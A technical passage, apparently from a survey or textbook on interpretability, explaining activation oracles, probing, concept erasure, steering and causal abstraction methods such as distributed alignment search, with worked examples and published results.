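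Karvonen and colleagues checked the oracle's answers using 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a known word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Its guesses were often wrong, and it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reduced this problem by asking for ten answers to each question and keeping an answer only when at least eight of the ten agreed. On a secret-word test, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items still had an answer.

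Natural language autoencoders explain activations without a researcher having to choose a question first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor is trained to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original.

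Both copies first train on summaries of texts written by another model, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text. At that stage the reconstructions typically capture 30–40% of the variation among activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

The text can be false even when the reconstruction is good, since the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

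They also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn each edit into a direction in activation space. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had read that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. This is evidence that the description captured something the model used, although the model's original behaviour on this prompt was sensitive to small changes.

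The descriptions still contain many false details about the text the model has read. Their general themes are more reliable than their specifics, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

The old question about powerful probes applies even more to these decoders, because they are language models with their own knowledge of the world. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested a forerunner of activation oracles on questions such as which currency a country uses. It answered 64% correctly when given activations from Llama 3.1 8B, but so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the original text and the question. Li and colleagues could also reconstruct much of the input text from the activations, so a decoder might recover the text and then answer from its own knowledge.

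They then tested the two sources of knowledge separately. When they trained the model under study on invented facts about fictional people, the decoder recovered none of them. When they trained the decoder on the facts instead, it gave the correct answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the type of fact, even though the activations came from a model that had not been trained on them. As in a control task, the activations did not contain the answer, so the decoder must have supplied it.

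Activation oracles do better on a version of the first test. Karvonen and colleagues taught models random combinations of attributes for 100 fictional people, then gave an oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. For open models, the oracles named attributes correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they were correct 35% of the time. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so the improvement is evidence that they read some knowledge from the activations. But a simple probe may be the better choice when a researcher already has a specific question and labelled examples. Bauer and colleagues gave oracles extra training on a set of narrow tasks and found that the oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes.

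## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can recover information that has no effect on the output, such as the value of the unused variable $D_1$ in the second circuit. Testing whether a model uses the information is harder than it looks, even when the model has only two internal numbers.

### Two numbers that usually agree

A hypothetical model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the key to the cabinets". Its state is a pair $(p, c)$, where $p$ is 1 if the subject ("key") is plural and −1 if it is singular, and $c$ is defined the same way for the noun nearest the verb ("cabinets"). Singular and plural subjects are equally common, and $p$ and $c$ agree on 90% of inputs. The model writes "are" when $c$ is positive and "is" when it is negative.

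A probe can read the subject's number from $p$ correctly every time. But setting $p$ to 0 changes none of the model's choices, so $p$ fails Harding's condition of use.

Real networks also carry information that they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to label the sentence pairs in MNLI. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose a label. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects. For comparison, they trained networks on equally large samples in which the property varied. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence:

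| Property probed (guessing scores 50%) | Property varied in training | Property was constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from word vectors trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, again whether or not tense had varied.

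They also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a third letter at random into half of the strings. This letter had nothing to do with the answer, yet probes could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded less of it, which suggests that networks encode irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

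### Erasing a property

A more direct test is to erase the property from the activations and check whether the outputs change. In iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, a researcher trains a linear probe with weight vector $w$ and then replaces each activation $h$ with

$h' = \left(I - \frac{ww^\top}{|w|^2}\right)h$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $w$, so the probe's score is now the same for every input. Other directions may still carry the property, so the researcher trains a new probe on the altered activations and repeats the process until no probe does better than guessing the most common label. In the example, the first probe has $w = (1, 0)$, and the projection turns $(p, c)$ into $(0, c)$.

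*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, presents a method that needs no trained probe and only one step. It rests on a theorem about linear probes trained with a convex loss, which includes the usual ones. Such a probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the property. LEACE makes the smallest change that equalises these averages:

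$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the part that covaries with the property, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a property with two values, this removes at most one direction of the rescaled activations.

In the two-number example, the formula turns $(p, c)$ into $(0,\ c - 0.8p)$. The second number now averages 0 for both singular and plural subjects. It always has the same sign as $c$, so the model's choices don't change, and we correctly conclude that the model was not using $p$.

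However, the sign of the second number still matches the subject's number on 90% of inputs. A linear probe trained in the usual way would not detect this, because the rare mismatches are large (1.8, compared with 0.2 for the matches) and cancel out the matches in the average. A nonlinear probe could recover the subject's number perfectly, since each combination of $p$ and $c$ gives a different value. Erasure therefore prevents only a particular kind of computation from recovering a property.

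### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used nullspace projection to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time from BERT's final activations, passed the result to its word-prediction layer and measured accuracy. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the results below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any erasure was 94%.

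| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
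| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well (always guessing the most common label scores 59%), but erasing them did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was only about 0.09 in size (p = 0.87). With so few properties, even a fairly strong correlation would not have been statistically significant.

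Other work found a closer connection between what a probe reads and what a model uses. According to Belinkov, a 2018 experiment by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model became better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Charles Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that models were more likely to rely on properties that were easier to extract. High probe accuracy can therefore be a reason to test whether the model uses a property, but it isn't enough to show that the model does.

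The damage in BERT was also uneven. When the word was hidden from the model, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

The largest effects in the table are hard to interpret, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves very little, as the random control confirms. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for the first three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). With nullspace projection, removing random directions now did more damage than erasing grammatical relations or the 45 tags, so those two results were not evidence that BERT uses these properties.

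They then tried LEACE and mean projection, which removes one direction for each value of the property:

| Property erased | Word accuracy with mean projection | With LEACE | With random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 79.5% | 86.8% | about 94% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 65.4% | 71.0% | about 94% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 86.9% | 90.2% | about 94% |

Erasing each property still did more harm than removing random directions, so the qualitative conclusion held. But the 87-point drop that Elazar and colleagues found for grammatical relations shrank to 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Even the results of these two methods differ by about a factor of two, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much BERT relies on the property.

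An unchanged output can also be misleading. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 tags from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than before. The later layers apparently rebuilt the tags from information that the linear erasure left behind.

### What else disappears with the property

Suppose we continue nullspace projection in the two-number example. After the first round, the state is $(0, c)$. A new probe can still predict the subject's number from $c$ with 90% accuracy, so the second round deletes $c$ too. The model can no longer choose between "is" and "are", and we would wrongly conclude that it had been using the subject's number.

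The random control would not reveal the mistake in a model with hundreds of dimensions, because removing two random directions would barely affect $c$. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last layer. This would not reveal the mistake either, because the retrained layer could predict $c$ from the label with 90% accuracy.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that even the first round can go wrong. They proved that a probe trained to separate two classes by the widest margin will give some weight to a correlated feature if that feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary, even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. If the first probe in the example were $w = (2, 1)$, one projection would change the second coordinate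 from $c$ to $0.8c - 0.4p$. This would mix the subject's number into a part of the state that did not previously contain it.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use a given concept. One classified whether two sentences contradict each other, without using the presence of negation words such as "never". Removing negation by nullspace projection should therefore not have affected its accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on negation.

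One reply is to change the property's value instead of deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) does this with a method called AlterRep, which pushes an activation to the opposite side of the probes' boundaries. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues argue that the worst problems are specific to deletion. They compared methods on the task from the two-number example, using BERT and Wikipedia sentences. They used separately trained probes to check whether each method changed the subject's number (completeness) and left the other noun's number alone (selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's).

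| Method, final layer of BERT | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear gradient method (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Nullspace projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

AlterRep was the most reliable method only in the last three layers. Nonlinear methods did better in the first nine, and no method was reliable in every layer. The comparison may be unfair to deletion, because the checking probes were never trained on activations without a grammatical number, and no English sentence would produce one. AlterRep also disturbed the other noun's number somewhat, so the objection about correlated information still applies.

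In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) avoid probes because a probe's boundary may differ from the one the model uses. They instead move the activation in the direction that most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". By Canby and colleagues' measures, their method was more reliable than earlier ones in Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. The method is less useful for finding out what a model relies on. At the final layer, the direction depends only on the two words' entries in the unembedding matrix, so the edit would favour "are" whether the model had been tracking the subject or the nearest noun.

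### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

Researchers can also steer a model by moving its activations along a probe's direction. A well-known case began with *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, although it was never given the state of the board.

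Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, not much better than probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The researchers then altered the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

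This looked like a nonlinear representation until 2023, when Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled the squares as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were about 99% accurate in the later layers, and adding or subtracting the probe's direction changed the moves the model predicted.

Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when $m \times t = 1$, so a linear probe cannot recover its colour from $m$ and $t$, because it cannot compute a product. The nonlinear probe could compute it, so it got the colours right but gave a misleading impression of how the model encoded them.

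### Truth directions, and why reading differs from writing

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction in the activations of Llama models that separates true statements from false ones, using simple statements such as which country a city is in. One probe used logistic regression, which fits a direction to classify the examples. Another used the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones. The probes were similarly accurate on new statements, but shifting the activations along the difference of averages was much more effective than shifting them along the logistic regression direction at making the model treat false statements as true, or true ones as false.

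For example, suppose a model adds $t$ copies of $(1, 0)$ to encode truth and $s$ copies of $(1, 1)$ to encode an unrelated property, so that $h = (t + s,\ s)$. The best probe for truth is $w = (1, -1)$, because its dot product with $h$ is exactly $t$. But adding $(1, -1)$ to $h$ raises $t$ by 2 and lowers $s$ by 1. The difference of averages points along $(1, 0)$, so adding it changes only $t$. The best direction for reading a property is therefore not always the best for changing it, and failed steering along a probe's direction is weak evidence that the model ignores the property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites accurate probes whose directions steer unreliably as a recurring problem.

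Marks and Tegmark also found that probes trained only on affirmative statements could fail on negated ones. In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler traced this to two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when a statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two, because nothing in its training data separates them. Steering with that mixture might work on affirmative statements, which would make it look like the general truth direction.

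### Predicting which features will steer

An edit's effect on the output depends on what later layers do with it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) uses this to distinguish between features that look alike. A language model asked for the colour of grass had two active features that both seemed to mean "green", judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

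The researchers then looked at which later features each one connected to. The feature with no effect led mainly to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When they asked the model for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature would steer the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the connections. Seeing the connections improved the ranking modestly, but it was still closer to random than to perfect.

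### What a probe and an intervention establish

Joshi and colleagues give refusal as an example. If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses requests, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested, but the same edit may not work on a new kind of jailbreak. An edit can also push activations outside their normal range and make the model respond in ways it never would without the edit.

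When the controls succeed, a probe and an intervention together can show that a property is available at a certain place in the model and that changing it there changes the output. They do not show how earlier layers computed the property or which later components read it. In Othello-GPT, probes recovered the board state and edits confirmed that the model used it, but neither showed how the model computed which discs each move had flipped. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), by a team that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, examined individual neurons to find out. Many seemed to apply narrow rules about particular moves and nearby squares. A program that applied the general rule for flipping discs could give the same probe accuracy and respond to the edits in the same way.

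## Causal abstraction: matching a network to an algorithm by intervention

We can know that Othello-GPT uses the board state without knowing what steps it takes to compute that state. In causal abstraction, the researcher first proposes the steps as an algorithm, then tests them by changing the network's intermediate results.

### Causal models and the definition of abstraction

A causal model consists of variables, the values each one can take, and a function for each variable that computes its value from other variables. The first same-relation circuit is a small example. Its inner variables $B_1$ and $B_2$ represent whether each pair matches, and its output $C$ compares them. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are activations, and its weights determine the functions. We intervene on either model by replacing a variable's function with a constant and running everything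 else as usual.

Let $L$ be the low-level model (the network) and $H$ the high-level one (the algorithm). $\text{Run}(L_i)$ is the full set of values in the network after an intervention $i$. To compare the two models we need two translations: $\tau$ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and $\omega$ turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

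$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same state. If $i$ only sets the inputs, the equation requires the algorithm to give the network's ordinary answers. Interventions on inner variables are what make the definition stricter than a behavioural test.

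The most common kind of abstraction is constructive, meaning that $\tau$ comes from grouping the network's variables. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of neurons, no neuron belongs to two groups, and a function computes the variable's value from the values in its group. In their 2023 theory paper, Geiger and colleagues show that every such grouping can be broken into three operations: dropping the neurons that belong to no group, merging each group into a single variable, and merging values whose differences don't matter to the algorithm. They illustrate the last operation with a bird trained to peck at anything red. A model of the bird can represent crimson and scarlet as one value, because changing one to the other doesn't affect the pecking.

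### A network small enough to check by hand

In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues give a neural network for the same-relation task, with weights chosen by hand. It takes four inputs, which we can again limit to 0 and 1. Writing $r(z)$ for the positive part of $z$ (that is, $z$ if it is above zero and 0 otherwise), the first four hidden units are

$h_1 = r(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = r(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = r(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = r(x_4 - x_3)$

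The sum $p = h_1 + h_2$ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and $q = h_3 + h_4$ does the same for the second pair. The next layer computes $r(p - q)$, $r(q - p)$, $p$ and $q$. The output adds these up with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, and then applies $r$ once more:

$y = r(|p - q| - 0.99p - 0.99q)$

An output of 0 or less means "true" (the pairs show the same relation), and a positive output means "false".

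| First pair | Second pair | Sum before the final cut-off | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 0 | True |
| Differs | Differs | −1.98 | True |
| One matches, the other differs | | 0.01 | False |

The proposed grouping assigns $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $B_1$, $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$, and $y$ to $C$. It leaves out the second hidden layer. $B_1$ is 1 when $h_1 = h_2$ and 0 otherwise.

To test the grouping, we run the network on the base input (0,0,1,0). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the sum is 0.01 and the answer is "false". On the source input (1,0,1,0), the first two hidden units are 1 and 0. We copy these values into the base run and finish the run. Now $p$ and $q$ are both 1, the sum is −1.98, and the answer changes to "true". The matching intervention on the algorithm sets $B_1$ to 0. $B_2$ is already 0, so the algorithm's answer is also "true".

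The result is more surprising with a different base, (0,0,0,0). The network outputs "true" on both this base and the source, but copying the same two hidden values into the base run makes it output "false". The algorithm again gives the same output, since $B_1$ is now 0 and $B_2$ is 1.

The values we copy have to come from a real run. No input can make both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ positive, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never both 1. If we set both to 1, the grouping would classify them as a match because they are equal, but the rest of the network would process them as if the first pair differed. Researchers therefore usually leave the translation undefined for values that no input produces. Patching from another run gives each group values that some input does produce.

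Suppose we had guessed the wrong grouping and assigned $h_1$ and $h_3$ to $B_1$. Take (0,0,0,0) as the base and (0,1,0,0) as the source. The only active hidden unit in the source run is $h_2$, so copying $h_1$ and $h_3$ replaces two zeros with two zeros, and the network still outputs "true". The algorithm outputs "false", because the first pair differs in the source. This one failure rules out the grouping but not the algorithm, which fits the same network perfectly under the other grouping.

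### Interchange-intervention accuracy and approximate abstraction

Patching whose result we compare with an algorithm's prediction is an interchange intervention, and interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these on which network and algorithm give the same output:

$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \left[\,\text{network's output after the swap} = \text{algorithm's output after the swap}\,\right]$

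The sum runs over $N$ pairs of a base $b$ and a source $s$, and the bracket equals 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 if not. The hand-built network has 16 possible inputs, which give 256 pairs. When we swap $B_1$ using the correct grouping, the network's output matches the algorithm's on all 256 pairs, an IIA of 100%. With the wrong grouping, it matches on 146 pairs, or 57%, little better than guessing between "true" and "false".

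Checking every pair soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Geiger and colleagues also built a larger version of the network for three shapes. It has only 81 inputs, but there are 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each inner variable. A language model has far more possible inputs, so researchers can test only a sample of the combinations.

Trained networks rarely reach 100% IIA, so researchers work with approximate abstraction. To score an approximation, they have to choose a measure of similarity between two states, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic to summarize the results. IIA counts two states as similar only if their outputs are equal, and takes the average.

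These choices can matter a great deal. In an example adapted from the 2023 paper, a system returns the last digit of a sum, so 7 + 8 gives 5. Someone proposes an algorithm that adds the two last digits but never drops the ten, so 7 + 8 gives 15. If all digits are equally common, the algorithm is right 55% of the time, its average error is 4.5, and its largest error is 10. An algorithm can also do well on average but always fail on a particular group of inputs. Geiger and colleagues suggest that for safety we may need a perfect match on some kinds of input and can accept a looser one elsewhere.

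Approximation also affects what we can say about a network's mistakes. Suppose a network fits the same-relation circuit except on one pair of different symbols, which it treats as a match. Whether the network misrepresents this pair depends on which algorithm we use to describe it. An algorithm with the exception built in would fit perfectly and involve no misrepresentation. To call the exception an error, we must prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. The 2025 paper suggests one reason to prefer it, which is that simpler algorithms may better predict what the network will do on new inputs.

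### Searching for a variable that no neuron holds

In a trained network, a variable is usually spread over many neurons that also encode other things, so no grouping of neurons will find it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the problem with a network that computes "$a$ and $b$" for two inputs that are 0 or 1. Its hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

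$h_1 = 0.94a - 0.34b, \quad h_2 = 0.34a + 0.94b$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8, and it gets all four inputs right. Suppose we try to swap the variable $a$ by copying $h_1$ from the source (1,1) into the base (0,1). The source has hidden values (0.60, 1.28) and the base has (−0.34, 0.94). After the copy, the base's hidden values sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". It should output "true", since $a$ and $b$ are now both supposed to be 1.

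If we first rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly $a$ and $b$. Swapping the first coordinate turns (0,1) into (1,1). When we undo the rotation, the hidden values are (0.60, 1.28), their sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true".

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. For activations $h_b$ from the base run and $h_s$ from the source run, the swap is

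$h' = R^\top\left[(1 - m) \odot Rh_b + m \odot Rh_s\right]$

Here $R$ is a rotation matrix, and $m$ is a list with a 1 for each rotated coordinate assigned to the variable and a 0 for the rest. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The coordinates marked 1 come from the source and the others from the base, and $R^\top$ undoes the rotation. The network then continues its computation from $h'$.

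For each pair, the researcher works out the algorithm's output $a_{b,s}$ after the matching swap. Training adjusts $R$ to minimise

$\ell(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R(a_{b,s})$

where $p_R(a_{b,s})$ is the probability that the network gives to this output after the swap. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Because $R$ has been fitted to one set of pairs, the researcher should then measure IIA on new ones.

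Geiger and colleagues tried this on small three-layer networks that had learned the same-relation task, with a random vector standing for each object. The networks answered perfectly even for objects they had not seen in training. Three algorithms, all of which solve the task, competed to explain them. These are the best IIAs, measured on the pairs used to fit the rotation:

| Inner variables of the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 1, best search over groups of neurons |
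|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Psychologists usually assume that people follow the first algorithm, which fits the first layer perfectly, but only after a rotation. The low scores in later layers make sense if the network has by then combined the two comparisons into an answer.

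A swap could also succeed if the coordinates stored both objects of the first pair, because copying the objects would also copy the relation between them. To check, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace they had found, looking for the identity of the first object. The IIA was 0.51, so the network seems to have encoded the relation itself.

The same check gave the opposite result for BERT. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned it on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the task was to say whether the first sentence implies the second. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that appeared to encode whether one word entails the other, with an IIA of 1.00. But the second rotation split it into parts that encoded the identities of the words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore stored the two words, and later layers presumably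 worked out the relation between them.

### How Alpaca compares prices

DAS still requires the researcher to decide how many coordinates a variable takes up. For an activation with 1,024 entries, a complete search would mean training 1,024 rotations. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number together with the rotation. Each variable gets the coordinates between two movable boundaries, $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$, and coordinate $k$ comes from the source in the proportion

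$m_k = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{k - b_j}{\beta}\right) \times \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - k}{\beta}\right)$

This proportion is near 1 well inside the boundaries and near 0 well outside them. The proportions change smoothly, so training can move the boundaries gradually. Lowering $\beta$ during training sharpens the edges, and in the final test every proportion is exactly 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions. Each prompt asked it to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then stated the item's price. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that would answer all of them correctly, and ran the search in 7 of the model's 32 layers, at each token from the first digit of the price onwards.

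| Inner variable or variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The algorithms make different predictions when we copy their variables from a source prompt into a base prompt. Suppose the limits in the base prompt are 2 and 8 dollars and the price is 1 dollar, so the answer is no. In the source prompt, the limits are 3 and 7 dollars and the price is 5 dollars. Copying "above the lower limit" from the source should change the answer to yes, since 1 dollar is also below the upper limit. Copying the midpoint should change nothing, because it is 5 dollars in both prompts. Copying the limits shouldn't change the answer either, because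 1 dollar is outside both ranges.

The first two algorithms clearly fit better, and they are compatible. Removing the second variable from the two-check algorithm gives the one-check algorithm, so a network that implements the two-check algorithm also implements the one-check algorithm. The IIA of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's accuracy on the task, which can happen when a swap puts the model in a state where it is more likely to answer correctly.

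Each successful variable took up only 5–10% of the activation. Alpaca had computed these variables by about layer 10, a token or two after the price, and later copied them to the last token of the prompt.

A rotation with 16.8 million adjustable numbers could fit chance features of the training prompts, so Wu and colleagues tested whether the alignments also worked on new prompts. A rotation trained only on the limits 5.49 and 8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 on those limits and 0.95 on the limits 2.51 and 5.51. The two-check alignment still scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The best alignment they found in a LLaMA model with random weights scored 0.69, while always giving the most common answer would score 0.66. That alignment fell to 0 on the same kinds of test.

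With the same alignment, Alpaca's output matched the algorithm's after 71% of swaps on 1,000 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model used the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly missed the right answer. But their algorithms always give the right answer, so none explains why Alpaca fails on 15% of prompts. An algorithm that also predicted the errors could in principle reach an IIA of 100%.

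### How Llama keeps track of beliefs

The Alpaca study tested one or two variables. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested a chain of steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In its stories, two characters each fill a container without seeing what the other does. For example, Bob fills one with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes her container holds, and "unknown" when asked about a container that the character knows nothing about.

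The proposed algorithm starts by giving each character, container and drink a tag that says whether it came first or second. It then takes two steps:

1. At each drink, it stores the tags of the character and container that go with it. When the question names Carla and her container, it uses their tags to look up the tag of the matching drink, "second".
2. It uses that tag to look up the drink itself, "coffee".

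Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. The model puts one copy of a tag (the address) next to information it may need later, and another copy (the pointer) where it will need that information. An attention head then matches the pointer (its query) with the address (its key) and brings the information forward. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this suits a model that reads a story before it gets the question.

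The clearest test uses the activation at the final token of the prompt, just before the answer. In a second story, the characters act in the opposite order, and Carla fills her container with tea. The researchers copy the final token's activation from this story into the first. If the activation holds nothing relevant, the answer will still be "coffee". If it already holds the drink, the answer will be "tea". But if it holds only the tag, which is "first" in the second story, the model will look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story.

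The answer was consistently "beer" when they copied the activation from any layer between 34 and 52. After layer 56, it was "tea" in all 80 cases. The model must therefore have looked up the drink somewhere between layers 52 and 56. They tested the other parts of the algorithm in a similar way, again with 80 pairs of stories each:

| Activations copied | Predicted effect | Layers where it appeared |
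|---|---|---|
| Both drink tokens, from a story with its two sentences in reverse order | The answer changes to the other drink | 33–38 |
| Character and container tokens, with the drink tokens held fixed | The answer changes to the other drink | 20–34 |

The second of these tests works only if the drink tokens are held fixed. Otherwise the new tags spread to both the address and the pointer, which still match each other, and the answer stays the same. A researcher who had patched the character and container tokens without an algorithm in mind might have concluded that those tokens didn't matter.

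Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a third lookback when a sentence in the story states that one character can see the other. Patching that sentence at layers 10–23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink, as did patching the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did. We would expect this if the address is in one place and the pointer in the other, since replacing only one leaves a mismatch. We are less certain what information this lookback retrieves, because we cannot distinguish the possibilities using stories with two characters.

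Prakash and colleagues also report results for Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-405B and a second set of stories. But they ran the main experiments on short stories for which the model had answered correctly, so the algorithm explains how the model succeeds on those stories. It may not explain the model's failures, or how the model handles beliefs in ordinary text.

### What a tested role adds to a probe

A probe trained on the final token at layer 40 might well have recovered the tag "first" or "second". The swap also showed what the model does with the tag, because changing the tag to a different value produced the answer that follows from that value. Erasure could at most have shown that the model needed something in the erased directions.

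DAS also addresses one difficulty in choosing a probe. Like a probe, it fits directions to labelled examples, but it uses the network's own later layers instead of a separate classifier. The search can therefore succeed only if those layers respond to the directions in the right way.

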